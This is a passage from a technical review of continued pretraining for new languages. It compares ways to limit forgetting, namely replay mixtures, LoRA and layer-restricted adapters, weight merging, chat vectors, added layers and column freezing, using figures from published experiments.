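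This suggests that languages which interfere in joint training also tend to damage each other in tuning. The evidence is indirect, though. The statistical model was trained on pairs of only ten languages and checked on pairs that contained languages from its training pairs, so it may be less accurate for the remaining 28. The scores also don't measure how many points a tuned model would lose on a test. Brinton and colleagues' few results from actual tuning showed no advantage for a shared script, since tuning on German harmed French about as much as tuning on Thai did.

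Whether to tune an existing model or train a new one depends partly on how long the training will run. With 2 billion weights, a tuned multilingual model had a lower loss in the chosen language than a new model for the first 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. After that, the new model had the lower loss. A curve fitted by Longpre and colleagues predicts that models with 8 billion weights would reach this crossover after about two and a half times as many tokens. These counts exclude the trillion tokens already used to train the multilingual model. They don't explain the crossover, but one possibility is that multilingual training leaves the weights in a state that further training undoes only slowly.

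The largest uncertainty is how much room a finished model has left. The single-language models behind the ATLAS transfer scores were trained on about 21 tokens per weight, and Foroutan and colleagues' larger models on about 33. Developers now often train on hundreds or thousands of tokens per weight, which could leave much less room for a new language. The evidence from ATLAS is mixed, since transfer scores got worse with longer training but the relative increase in loss from adding languages got smaller. The first Swallow lost less English at 70B than at smaller sizes, which fits the idea that size provides room, but the 70B model's lower learning rate could also explain it.

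OpenEuroLLM's new open model, *Prelude 9B*, makes a direct test possible. It has 9.1 billion weights and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, or about 1,100 per weight. The data covers 36 languages and is about 80% English. The developers saved a checkpoint roughly every 20 billion tokens and have published intermediate checkpoints along with the training data and settings. A researcher could tune an early and a late checkpoint on the same text in a new language and compare how much each loses in English, Polish and code for the same gain in that language. If the late checkpoint loses more, the model may be running out of room, although that checkpoint also has more to forget. The researcher could also use the public training data for a comparison run without the new language.

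## How much old data must be mixed in to prevent the loss?

Developers most often protect a model's old abilities with replay, which means mixing old data into the new training text, but the amount varies widely. English replay made up a tenth of the training text for the first Swallow models, while *Jais 3* reserved a quarter for old text. The model gets worse at English or code if there is too little replay, but excess replay uses up training that could have gone to the target language.

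### Why replay works

If a share r of the training text is old, training lowers a weighted average of two losses:

L_mix = (1 − r) × L_target + r × L_old

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, describe the second term as a regulariser, a penalty that discourages the model from drifting away from what it could already do. The gradient is the same weighted average of the two separate gradients, so a small step changes the old loss by:

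ΔL_old ≈ −η × [(1 − r)(g_target · g_old) + r (g_old · g_old)]

When the two kinds of text interfere, the dot product of their gradients is negative, so training on the new text raises the old loss. Replay always pushes the old loss down, because the dot product of the old gradient with itself is never negative. In the toy model, with a gradient of (1, 2) for the new text, (1, −1) for the old text and a step size of 0.1, the old loss changes by 0.1 − 0.3r per step, where r is the fraction of replayed text. The old loss rises by 0.1 without replay and stays level with one third replay. At that fraction, the target loss falls by 0.3 per step instead of 0.5.

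When tuning of a finished model begins, the gradient of the loss on the old text is close to zero, so replaying that text has little effect in the first steps. As training on the new text moves the weights away from their starting values, the loss on the old text rises and its gradient grows, so replay does more to move the weights back. A small share of old text can be enough because many changes to the weights make almost no difference to the target language, and training on the new text barely counteracts replay's effect on those changes.

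Bethune and colleagues measured how much replay is needed when tuning on a small amount of new text. They trained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, then tuned each on up to 30 million tokens from one of 12 sources. These included program code, medical papers and the proceedings of the European Parliament, which are in many languages. With 1% replay, loss on the old data hardly rose, and the models learned the new text about as well as without replay. When new text was very scarce, replay could improve results on that text by keeping the model from memorising the few examples.

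They fitted this formula, in which D is the number of new tokens and N the number of weights:

L_old(after) = L_old(before) + A × D^β / ((1 + B × r) × N)^α + E

Replay therefore has the same effect in the formula as making the model larger. For the parliamentary proceedings, B is 1,849, so 1% replay is equivalent to having 19 times as many weights. For the largest model and 30 million tokens, 1% replay reduces the predicted rise in loss on the old data from about 0.17 to 0.07.

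Learning a language takes far more text than Bethune and colleagues used. If the formula still held at 100 billion tokens, over 3,000 times their maximum, loss on the old data would rise by about 0.3 even with 1% replay. That is too far outside the formula's range for the estimate to be reliable, but it gives a reason to doubt that 1% is enough for a new language.

### From 1% to 80% English

In *Breaking Language Barriers*, Zheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested replay in a complete switch from English to Chinese. They trained English models in 40 sizes, the largest with 5.5 billion weights, then continued training them on Chinese. Both stages used 20 tokens per weight and the same learning rates, so the second stage raised the learning rate back to its original peak. The tokenizer covered both languages from the start, so the vocabulary did not change.

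Models tuned from an English model needed 25% to 50% fewer Chinese tokens than models trained from scratch to reach the same Chinese loss. But without replay, the tuned models forgot much of their English. In a model with 1.4 billion weights, the English loss rose from 2.40 to 3.68. In terms of perplexity, this is like going from a choice among 11 equally likely tokens to a choice among 40. Smaller models forgot even more.

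The team then trained versions of the 1.4-billion-weight model on data that was 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 80% English. In every version, the English loss rose early in training, then eventually fell below its starting value. After an early difference, versions trained with the same amount of computing on Chinese text reached the same Chinese loss, whatever the share of English.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that replay does not hold back learning of the target language. This is true per Chinese token, but most developers have a fixed total budget, and a larger English share leaves less of it for Chinese. Their own formula for the Chinese loss shows how much this matters:

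L = E + A / N^0.40 + B / (D^0.20 × N^0.08)

Here D is the number of Chinese tokens, and the last term is the part of the loss due to limited Chinese text. The table shows how much that part grows when English takes up some of a fixed budget. The last column shows how much longer the developer would have to train to keep all the Chinese text.

| English share | Increase in the part of the Chinese loss due to limited text | Training needed to keep all the Chinese text |
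|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 1.05 times as much |
| 10% | 2% | 1.11 times |
| 30% | 7% | 1.43 times |
| 50% | 15% | 2 times |
| 80% | 38% | 5 times |

Making English 10% of the training data does very little harm to the model's Chinese, so a developer who is unsure has good reason to include at least that much. Beyond about half, the harm grows quickly. Zheng and colleagues also found that English test scores improved only marginally beyond 50%, while Chinese scores declined slightly.

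The paper gives inconsistent figures for the best share of old data. It recommends 10% to 30% in one place and 5% to 30% in another, and the appendix calls about 30% the best balance. The appendix also says that 30% keeps the English loss below its starting value, but the main text reports that the loss eventually fell below that value with even the lowest shares. Perhaps it took much longer to recover with the lower shares.

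### A temporary loss

The early rise in English loss is consistent with how replay works, since the old text starts to counteract the change only after the weights have moved. Other projects have seen the same pattern. In *An Empirical Comparison of Vocabulary Expansion and Initialization Approaches for Language Models*, Mundra, Kishore and colleagues (2024) added tokens for German, Russian, Hindi and Tamil to RoBERTa, a small English model that fills in hidden words. They then trained it on 2.5 billion tokens, split equally among those four languages and English.

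English scores fell at first on all three kinds of task tested, then improved as training continued. This recovery did not lower scores in the other languages. The extra training caused the initial drop, which the new tokens alone can't explain. Mundra and colleagues proved that if each new token starts as a weighted average of existing ones, the model's most likely next token stays the same for any text in the old vocabulary. They also found that before the extra training, English scores were almost the same for all the ways of adding tokens to RoBERTa.

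RoBERTa has only 125 million weights, and the team trained each checkpoint on English examples of the task before testing it. That training may have hidden some of the loss, so the true drop could have been larger.

Short trial runs are misleading when the decline in English is temporary. A developer who tests several shares of English over the first few billion tokens may see English get worse in every run and choose more replay than the full run needs. Comparing runs after English has started to recover is safer, or at least checking whether the loss on the old data is still rising. The timing of replay can matter too. In the Basque runs, including English in only the first tenth of training was enough to preserve the model's ability to learn from examples.

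Some losses may last, however. The model stays worse if the developer stops training before it recovers, or if the replay text does not cover some ability that the model learned from the original text.

### Do heavily trained models need more?

Zheng and colleagues' English models had trained on only 20 tokens per weight, whereas Llama 3.1 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight. Zheng and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it affects how to interpret their most encouraging result.

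For a lightly trained model, replay is also useful new training. The 1.4-billion-weight model had been trained on about 28 billion tokens of English, and a second stage of the same length with 30% English added another 8.4 billion, or 30% more. That extra English text would have improved the model's English even without the Chinese text, so an English loss below its starting value doesn't show that the Chinese did no harm. For Llama 3.1 8B, a run of 100 billion tokens with 30% English would add only 0.2% to the model's existing training data, so there would be little new English to offset any damage.

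Results from heavily trained models are less favourable. Chaudhary's Nepali version of Llama-3.2-1B got worse at English even though half of the text used to tune it was English, and the first Swallow models did too, despite replay. In both cases, the replay text came from public collections rather than Meta's original training data, which may have made it less effective.

The learning rate also changes how much replay a model needs. Chaudhary's half-English mixture harmed Qwen3-0.6B's English only at the higher of two learning rates. Bethune and colleagues, who found 1% replay sufficient, tuned at one thirtieth of the original peak rate, whereas Zheng and colleagues used the full peak rate. A recommended share is therefore hard to apply without knowing the learning rate used with it.

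Spiegelhalter, Franke and Hutter (2025) report a more hopeful result in *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities*. They took SmolLM2-1.7B, a small model already trained on about 11 trillion tokens, and tuned it on simple reasoning puzzles, such as working out where a person is after a series of moves. They tried replay shares from 5% to 25% and runs of 10 million to 1 billion tokens. A share between 5% and 10% was enough to maintain the average score on eight general tests, and more replay brought no meaningful benefit.

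So heavy training does not always require a lot of replay. But the puzzles were in English and used a tiny vocabulary, which makes them a much smaller change than a new language. The team also didn't test replay shares between zero and 5%, so even less might have been enough.

### Can a formula predict the right share?

Two papers from 2024 propose formulas to replace some of the trial and error in choosing a mixture such as Geely's. They studied subjects such as finance and chemistry, so their numbers don't apply directly to languages, but they show what the right share of old data depends on.

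Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CMR Scaling Law*, define a *critical mixture ratio*, the largest share of new text that still meets certain conditions on the old loss. By the end of training, the old loss must be no more than 0.05 above its starting value, and it must have stopped rising or nearly so. They express the second condition through a combined quantity:

F = L_new + λ × (rise in L_old − 0.05)

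F has to start falling before training ends. The team used values of λ between 100 and 7,000, so even a slow rise in the old loss outweighs a much faster improvement on the new text.

They trained four models with 460 million to 3.1 billion weights on 200 billion tokens of Chinese, English and code. They then tuned them on 20 billion tokens with different shares of financial text and fitted a curve for each model. For the smallest, the critical ratio R* is:

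R* = 0.2252 × T^0.2694 − 0.4814

T is the length of the run in units of 0.2 billion tokens. For 20 billion tokens, T is 100 and T^0.2694 is about 3.46, so R* is 0.2252 × 3.46 − 0.4814, or about 0.298. At most 29.8% of the text should therefore be financial, leaving about 70% for replay. The limit was higher for larger models, reaching 47.8% for the one with 3.1 billion weights. For the smallest model, it was also higher for academic papers (36.7%) than for financial text, probably because papers had already made up about a tenth of its original training data.

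The critical ratio rises with the length of the run, because the loss on old data has more time to stop rising and start falling. For the smallest model, the formula gives 16% new text for 10 billion tokens and 52% for 50 billion. The formula fails below about 3.4 billion tokens, where it gives a negative share, and above about 217 billion, where it gives more than 100%.

Gu and colleagues recommend so much replay because their condition is very strict. In their experiments, the loss on old data rose by less than 0.02 as long as new text made up no more than three quarters of the mix. Many developers would accept such a small rise in exchange for two or three times as much new text.

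Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, let the developer choose how much loss to accept. They tuned Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 billion to 4 billion weights on mixtures of general text and one of six subjects. They then fitted a formula that predicts the loss on either kind of text:

L = E + A / N^α + B × s^η / D^β + C / (s + ε)^γ

N is the number of weights, D is the total number of tokens, and s is the share of the kind of text whose loss the formula predicts, which is general text when predicting forgetting. The first few per cent matter most because the last term depends on s + ε. The constant ε is typically about 0.1, so going from no general text to 10% doubles s + ε, while going from 50% to 60% raises it by only a sixth.

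In one example, a developer tunes the 1.8-billion-weight model on 10 billion tokens and wants as much chemistry text as possible without raising the general loss by more than 3%, from 2.860 to about 2.946. The formula gives a mix of 92.4% chemistry and 7.6% general text. Que and colleagues then trained models with similar shares to check it.

| General text | General loss | Chemistry loss |
|---|---|---|
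| 0% | 3.467 | 1.722 |
| 6% | 2.985 | 1.727 |
| 7.6% | 2.945 | 1.729 |
| 10% | 2.905 | 1.732 |

The prediction was accurate. In the table, replay with 10% general text lowered the general loss by 0.56 compared with no replay and raised the chemistry loss by only 0.01. This prevented most of the forgetting, though the general loss was still above its starting value.

The formula also covers the case where new text is scarce, which is common for small languages. With only 5 billion tokens of music text, the best mixture had 73% music and 27% general text. The music loss was 0.731 with this mixture and only slightly higher with 80% music (0.740) or 20% music (0.749).

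Que and colleagues did not study multilingual tuning, but their formula fitted the results for medical text, which was in Chinese, worse than the results for the other text, which was in English. A developer who wants to use such a formula for a language would need to refit it with trial runs on that language. A share of old data that worked for one developer also may not suit another. In its review of earlier work, *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) notes that the most useful mixture changes with the scale of training, the capacity of the model and the repetition of limited text.

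### Mixing in the new data earlier

All these methods add old text while the model learns something new. A developer who trains a model from scratch can also include some of the later material in the original training. *Mix Early, Forget Less* (2026) reports that when this material makes up a few per cent of the original mixture, the ability it teaches is more resistant to later forgetting.

*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with the same approach on small models trained in three stages. In the main example, a model with 135 million weights was trained first on about 10 billion tokens of web text, then on texts about music, and finally on texts about chemistry. The researchers tested how much it forgot about music during the last stage. In some versions, they had already mixed part or all of the music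 text into the first stage, where it made up at most 300 million tokens, or about 3% of the total.

Right after the music stage, all versions predicted music texts about equally well. After the chemistry stage, those with more early exposure had forgotten less. An ordinary test after the music stage would therefore not have shown the benefit.

The versions with early exposure had also seen more music text in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a second comparison in which every model saw each music text exactly once. Moving more of the music text into the first stage made the model worse at music right after the second stage but better after the third. They recommend dividing the material between the first and second stages, and suggest that early exposure lets the model store the ability in features that later training disturbs less. Early mixing also helped in a model with 1 billion weights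 and when the second stage taught the model to follow instructions. Adding replay during the second stage further reduced later forgetting.

None of these experiments involved a new human language. If languages behave the same way, a developer who plans to tune a model for Japanese and then for conversation could protect its Japanese by including some Japanese text from the start. Early exposure might also help explain why Llama 2 7B Chat kept its English exam scores during tuning for Chinese but lost much of its safety training, which Meta had added late. Someone tuning a downloaded model can't change its original training mixture, but they can choose a base model whose training data included the target language.

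### What should the old data contain?

A large amount of replay isn't enough to protect an ability if the replay text contains few examples of it. In Spiegelhalter and colleagues' experiments, replaying educational web pages preserved the average score on the general tests, but scores on GSM8K, a math test, fell. Adding a small proportion of mathematical text to the replay data largely fixed this. A developer who wants to preserve programming ability should likewise include code rather than rely on English web pages.

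Mixing in code may protect other skills as well as programming. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Multilingual Continual Pretraining*, tuned Llama 3.1 8B and two other models on groups of languages, using roughly 100 million tokens of text. They repeated the runs with 50 million tokens of code added, so that code made up a third of the total. The models had to identify the topic of a news item, with three solved examples in the prompt. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B in languages it had just trained on.

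| Languages | Base model | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of text (Chinese and German) | 76.6 | 64.2 | 68.5 |
| Medium amount of text | 65.9 | 52.5 | 62.8 |

The model got worse even in the languages that the training was supposed to improve, and adding code recovered part of the loss. Code also reduced the loss in related third languages. Their average accuracy fell by between 20% and 44% of its original value without code, depending on the group, and by between 11% and 37% with it. Code made almost no difference to translation from Chinese and German into English, where the score fell from 28.0 to 25.5 without code and to 25.4 with it.

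Llama 3.1's original training included code, so the added code may have worked as replay and helped the model keep more of its ability to use the examples in the prompt, much as English helped in the Basque runs. But the runs with code were also 50% longer, and Li and colleagues did not compare code with the same amount of English text. They tested only one proportion of code, so we can't tell from their results what proportion would be best.

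The original training data for many open models is secret, so developers have to guess what it contained. They may not always need exact copies of it. *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models* (2024) proposes mixing in generic or even random data, either when a model first learns a set of facts or when it later learns others. The paper derives conditions under which this reduces forgetting, and they do not require the added data to come from the original training set. However, a language or the ability to program is much more complex than isolated facts, and protecting it may take text much closer to the original.

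## What can be done when the old training data is not available?

When a base model's training data is secret, the group tuning it may have no original text to replay. Replay also takes more computing when a model already handles many languages. Google trained Gemma 3 on more than 140, and Owodunni and Kumar (2025) point out in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models* that replaying text in so many could take too much. The alternatives either limit which weights training can change or combine the weights of several models.

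### LoRA

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, and ordinary tuning changes every entry. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps each original matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the model calculates with:

W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the developer chooses a rank of 16. B then has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Training adjusts 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. One of A and B starts at zero, so the model starts out identical to the base model.

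The rank limits how varied the changes can be. With a rank of 1, B might be the column (1, 2) and A the row (3, −1), which makes the rows of BA (3, −1) and (6, −2). One row will be a multiple of the other whatever values B and A take in training. But the rank doesn't limit how large the changes are, so the model can still lose old abilities with W frozen. Llama-3-Chinese lost about 27 points on HumanEval even though its developers used LoRA.

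In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full training, which changes all the weights. They trained Llama 2 7B on up to 20 billion tokens of either Python code or mathematical web pages, and searched for the best learning rate for each method. They measured forgetting by the average score on three English tests of common sense and science.

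On code, full training scored 26.3% on HumanEval and LoRA with a rank of 256 scored 22.4%, but LoRA kept a higher English average (61.7 against 54.5). LoRA needed all 20 billion tokens to learn about as much as full training did from 4 billion. Even at the same HumanEval score, LoRA seemed to cause less forgetting. On mathematics, full training was the better choice because it scored 29.3% on GSM8K, against 20.3% for LoRA, and forgetting was almost equal. The changes made by full training had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than developers typically allow LoRA, which may be why LoRA learned less.

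Other comparisons also found that how well LoRA protects old abilities depends on the settings. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, but could forget more at high learning rates. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that ordinary LoRA still lost a substantial part of the old ability. Penalizing changes that mattered to that ability saved about 4 points, but calculating the penalty requires some text that resembles the old data.

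LoRA can learn too little of a new language to be useful. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging*, Alexandrov, Raychev and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on about 26 billion tokens of mostly Bulgarian text. Full training raised the average Bulgarian test score from 44.2 to 51.8, while LoRA raised it only to 45.3. Full training lowered the Bulgarian loss by 0.559 and raised the English loss by 0.051, while LoRA lowered the Bulgarian loss by 0.180 and raised the English loss by 0.017. With both methods, the English loss rose by about 0.09 for each unit the Bulgarian loss fell, so in this experiment LoRA protected English only by learning less Bulgarian. The team did not search thoroughly for the best LoRA settings, so LoRA might have learned more with better ones.

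### Adapters only in the first and last layers

Owodunni and Kumar tried to improve on LoRA by choosing which layers to add the thin matrices to. Earlier studies had translated a model's internal activity at each layer into words. In models trained mostly on English, the first layers represented a text in its own language, the middle layers represented it in English, and the last layers turned it back into the original language. A new language might therefore need changes only in the first and last layers, and leaving the middle layers unchanged should protect the model's English and reasoning.

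The LayRA method adds rank-8 LoRA matrices to the first ten and last two of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers. It also trains the weights that represent tokens at the input and output. In tests on Swahili with between one and ten layers at each end, this combination of layers gave the best balance.

They then trained a separate model for each of Galician, Swahili and Urdu, using about 1.2 billion tokens per language and no replay. Galician is close to Spanish and Portuguese. Swahili uses the Latin alphabet but isn't related to any language Llama officially supports. Urdu is very close to Hindi but uses a different script. The table shows accuracy on XNLI, where guessing would score about 33%.

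| Target language and method | Target language | English | Spanish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Galician 47.6, Swahili 39.2, Urdu 36.4 | 54.9 | 51.3 | 49.0 |
| Galician, full training | 50.9 | 50.9 | 47.3 | 33.9 |
| Galician, LoRA | 54.0 | 54.3 | 49.3 | 45.7 |
| Galician, LayRA | 54.0 | 55.8 | 50.6 | 48.1 |
| Swahili, full training | 45.5 | 52.9 | 44.4 | 34.2 |
| Swahili, LoRA | 47.7 | 55.9 | 48.8 | 45.3 |
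| Swahili, LayRA | 45.3 | 54.2 | 47.4 | 46.8 |
| Urdu, full training | 39.7 | 49.9 | 34.9 | 35.8 |
| Urdu, LoRA | 42.7 | 55.8 | 42.9 | 39.1 |
| Urdu, LayRA | 41.0 | 57.1 | 43.8 | 42.0 |

LoRA and LayRA reached the same score in Galician, so their effects on other languages can be compared directly. LayRA kept 1.3 to 2.4 points more in the other three languages, but XNLI has about 2,500 questions per language, so each of these differences could be due to chance. LayRA improved Swahili less than LoRA did, and it did worse in English and Spanish. The evidence that LayRA is better than LoRA is therefore weak.

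Both methods did much better than full training, which reduced Hindi scores almost to the level of guessing in every case. Their advantage did not always come from learning less. On XCOPA, a test of common sense, full training raised the Swahili score from 55.0 to 66.8, and LoRA raised it to 66.2. But the Spanish score fell from 81.4 to 57.4 with full training and only to 70.6 with LoRA. A loss of 11 points in a third language is still large, and LayRA did no better, with a Spanish score of 69.6.

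Urdu had the worst results overall, and tuning for it hurt Hindi even though the two languages are closely related. Owodunni and Kumar attribute this to Llama 3.1's tokenizer, which cuts Urdu script into many small fragments. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B has better support for Arabic script, which Urdu uses, and the version tuned for Urdu kept more of its ability in other languages than the version tuned for Swahili did.

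LayRA's choice of layers fits Ahuja and Blevins's finding that restoring some middle layers recovered much of the comprehension lost in tuning. *Enemray* (2026) makes the same choice for Hassaniya, an Arabic variety spoken mainly in Mauritania. Its developers trained only the first ten and last two of 42 layers on raw text, then adapted every layer during instruction tuning.

### Branch-and-Merge

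Alexandrov and colleagues proposed a way to limit changes without freezing anything. Their method, Branch-and-Merge, has four steps:

1. Divide the training text into slices.
2. Train one copy of the model on the first slice and another on the second.
3. Merge the two copies by averaging their weights.
4. Start again from the merged model with the next two slices.

Suppose a weight starts at 0.50, and one copy moves it to 0.58 and the other to 0.54. The merged weight is 0.56, so most of the change remains. If the copies instead move it to 0.56 and 0.46, the merged weight is 0.51, and the change nearly vanishes. Averaging keeps changes that both slices produce and removes much of the noise from either one. The copies also train in parallel, so the model takes fewer consecutive steps. In the Bulgarian runs, the weights ended up about two thirds as far from their starting values as in ordinary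 training with the same amount of computing.

The main Bulgarian runs used 82 billion tokens of Bulgarian and 17 billion of replay data, divided into eight slices. The team also tried ordinary training at half the learning rate.

| Training of Llama 3 8B | Bulgarian tests | English tests | Bulgarian loss | English loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 | 63.9 | 1.695 | 2.042 |
| Ordinary | 53.1 | 64.8 | 1.018 | 2.138 |
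| Ordinary, half the learning rate | 52.6 | 65.1 | 1.055 | 2.098 |
| Branch-and-Merge | 53.4 | 66.2 | 1.061 | 2.097 |

English test scores rose in every run, probably because the replay text included instructions and worked mathematics problems. Loss is therefore the better measure of forgetting here, and Branch-and-Merge cut the rise in English loss from 0.096 to 0.055. The score on TriviaQA, which tests recall of English facts, fell from 71.6 to 63.8 with ordinary training but only to 67.7 with Branch-and-Merge.

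Simply halving the learning rate, however, gave almost the same loss as merging in both languages. At equal Bulgarian loss, merging scored 0.8 points higher on the Bulgarian tests and 1.2 points higher on the English ones, with one run of each method. Merging had a clearer advantage over LoRA. In the smaller Bulgarian experiment, English loss rose by 0.07 for each unit of improvement in Bulgarian loss with merging, compared with about 0.09 with LoRA.

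For German, the team first used only English web text as replay, about an eighth of the mixture. Ordinary training raised the German average from 52.8 to 53.5 and lowered the English average from 63.9 to 60.8. Branch-and-Merge did slightly better, with 54.2 in German and 61.8 in English. Adding German instructions and broadening the replay mixture to include code and English instructions then raised the scores to 57.7 and 65.8, so the choice of text mattered more than the merging. All these runs included some replay, so they don't show how well merging works without it. Still, the team didn't have Meta's training data and built the replay mixture from public collections.

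In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, averaging weights within a single run replaced English text well on Basque multiple-choice tests, but less well when the model had to write out solutions to mathematics problems in Basque. Llama 2 7B solved 9.6% of these problems after training that included English text and 5.6% after training on Basque with averaged weights. After training on Basque alone without averaging, it solved 1.9%, slightly below the base model's 2.4%.

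### Adding a chat vector

A developer who trains a model on raw text in a new language usually also wants it to follow instructions, but may have few examples in that language. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, take this ability from an existing model by arithmetic on the weights. Meta released Llama 2 both before and after instruction and safety training. Subtracting the first set of weights from the second gives the *chat vector*, the total change made by that training. The developer then adds it to a version of Llama 2 trained on the new language:

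new model = language-adapted model + (chat model − base model)

If a weight is 0.30 in the base model and 0.34 in the chat model, its entry in the chat vector is +0.04. If training on Chinese moved the same weight from 0.30 to 0.25, adding the entry gives 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. The developer does this for every weight, without further training.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on versions of Llama 2 7B trained on Traditional Chinese. GPT-4 graded the models' answers to 80 questions, with scores out of 10.

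| Model | English | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's chat model | 7.91 | 5.23 |
| Chinese text, then Chinese instruction tuning | 1.64 | 6.33 |
| Chinese text, then the chat vector | 7.04 | 6.58 |

The chat vector gave a slightly higher score in Chinese than instruction tuning and prevented most of the loss in English. It also carried over some safety training. In a 13B model, 13.5% of answers to prompts about insults were unsafe with the chat vector, compared with 66.0% after Chinese instruction tuning. Huang and colleagues have only weak evidence for their claim that the method also preserves knowledge, because all the models scored 26% to 27% on Chinese exam questions with four options, where guessing would score about 25%.

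Adding the vector can also make a model answer in English again. When the full vector was added to another group's Chinese version of Llama, only 20.9% of the answers to safety questions were in Chinese. Adding half the vector instead raised this to 99.9%, but the quality score fell from 7.07 to 4.61 and unsafe answers about insults rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. The best results came from instruction tuning the model in Chinese before adding half the vector. It then always answered in Chinese, scored 7.89 and gave unsafe answers about insults 1.5% of the time.

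Owodunni and Kumar did nearly the same calculation in a different order. They took the change that LayRA had made to the base model, multiplied it by 0.7 and added it to Meta's instruction-tuned model. Compared with the original instruction-tuned model, XNLI scores improved in Galician, Swahili and Urdu. Mathematics scores improved in Swahili and Urdu but fell in Galician, and exam scores fell in Urdu and Galician.

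These sums work only if the models' weights match. Extending the vocabulary breaks the match for the weights that represent tokens. When Huang and colleagues used a model with a larger vocabulary than its base, they left those weights out of the addition.

### Keeping the old layers beside new ones

Control LLM, the method by Wei and colleagues, leaves the original layers in place and adds trainable copies of some of them. Both versions of a layer process the same input, and the model blends their outputs:

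h = (1 − α) × h_old + α × h_new

The copies start identical to the originals, so the blend changes nothing at first. In some versions, α is fixed at 0.5 and a penalty keeps the two outputs from becoming very different. In the version for Chinese, the model calculates α separately for each token, so the new layer can have more weight for some tokens than for others.

In the team's Chinese run on Llama 3.1 8B, Control LLM scored 57.0 on C-Eval, and full training scored 59.0. A hybrid version, which also stacks some new layers on top of old ones, almost matched full training at 58.9. On MMLU, the base model scored 65.4, the fully trained model 64.9 and the hybrid 65.7. The hybrid's advantage over full training is small because full training had done little damage.

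The method made a much larger difference when Wei and colleagues tuned the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics. Full training and Control LLM reached almost the same score on hard problems (38.5 and 38.1), but MMLU fell from 72.4 to 7.3 with full training and only to 68.1 with Control LLM. A score of 7.3 is far below what guessing would give, so the fully trained model had probably stopped answering in the expected form. But Control LLM's extra layers take memory and computing every time someone uses the model.

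### Freezing the weights that English uses most

Repairs made after training may come too late for models that already follow instructions, according to Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*. Their method decides what to protect before training begins. It runs 500 English examples through the model and gives each weight a score:

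importance = size of the weight × typical strength of its input

A weight of 0.5 with an input strength of 2 scores 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, while a weight of 0.8 with an input strength of 0.5 scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Each column of a matrix handles one input, so the method adds up the scores in each column and freezes the half with the highest totals. It then trains the other columns on raw text in the new language.

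The researchers tested this on OLMo 2, an open model trained almost entirely on English, using 200 million tokens each of Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo. The table gives averages over the five languages for the 7B model. AdaLoRA is a version of LoRA that divides the available rank unevenly among matrices. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions in English.

| Method | Translation into the target | Reading in the target | IFEval | GSM8K | HumanEval |
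|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 20.1 | 33.4 | 67.5 | 79.6 | 44.5 |
| Full training | 30.7 | 39.3 | 45.6 | 60.8 | 22.2 |
| AdaLoRA | 19.9 | 31.8 | 66.9 | 72.1 | 37.2 |
| Half the columns frozen at random | 30.2 | 39.4 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 32.8 |
| Most important half frozen | 31.0 | 40.3 | 66.9 | 75.2 | 39.9 |

Of all the methods, this one has the clearest comparison with full training at equal gain. Freezing the most important columns did as well as full training in the target languages, and the HumanEval score fell by 4.6 points, compared with 22.3 for full training. Freezing random columns gave about the same gain but protected English and programming less, so the choice of columns matters. AdaLoRA lost 7 points on HumanEval without improving on either target-language test, although the team did not search for the best settings for each method.

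Freezing whole columns also mattered. When the researchers froze the highest-scoring weights individually in the Igbo model, its IFEval score was 45.7, compared with 67.0 for whole columns. Training can still change how the model uses an input if only some of the weights attached to it are frozen. The share of frozen columns sets the balance between old and new abilities. The team recommends at least 60% for developers who prioritize the old abilities and less than 40% for those who prioritize the target language.

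The examples don't have to come from the original training data. For Igbo, a public set of instructions worked about as well as OLMo's own. Results were similar with the newer OLMo 3. *Preserve to Expand* (2026) later used this kind of freezing to add languages to a speech recognition system.

Yamaguchi and colleagues measured old abilities only in English and in code, so we don't know whether freezing the columns that English uses most also protects languages other than English and the target language. They also used far less text than most projects that tune for a national language, and the frozen half might limit learning in a run of 100 billion tokens.

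### Why there is no overall ranking

No study has tested all these methods on the same model with the same text, so they are hard to compare. The amount of training ranged from 0.2 billion tokens for column freezing to about 100 billion for Branch-and-Merge. Full training lowered MMLU by 0.5 points in Wei and colleagues' Chinese run and by 3.8 in Yamaguchi and colleagues' runs, so there was much less damage to prevent in the Chinese run. The chat vector is even harder to compare, because it replaces instruction tuning and can follow any of the other methods that keep the model's shape.

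Developers also rarely have to choose between these methods and replay. Public web text, code and instructions can stand in for a secret training set, as they did in the Bulgarian and German runs. If such text is available, replay may be the better first choice. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede and Chen (2026) adjusted the replay during training according to what the model was forgetting. Their method balanced new learning against forgetting at least as well as model merging did. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest combining column freezing with replay or merging, but have not tested the combination.

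## Do instruction tuning and reinforcement learning in one language have the same cost?

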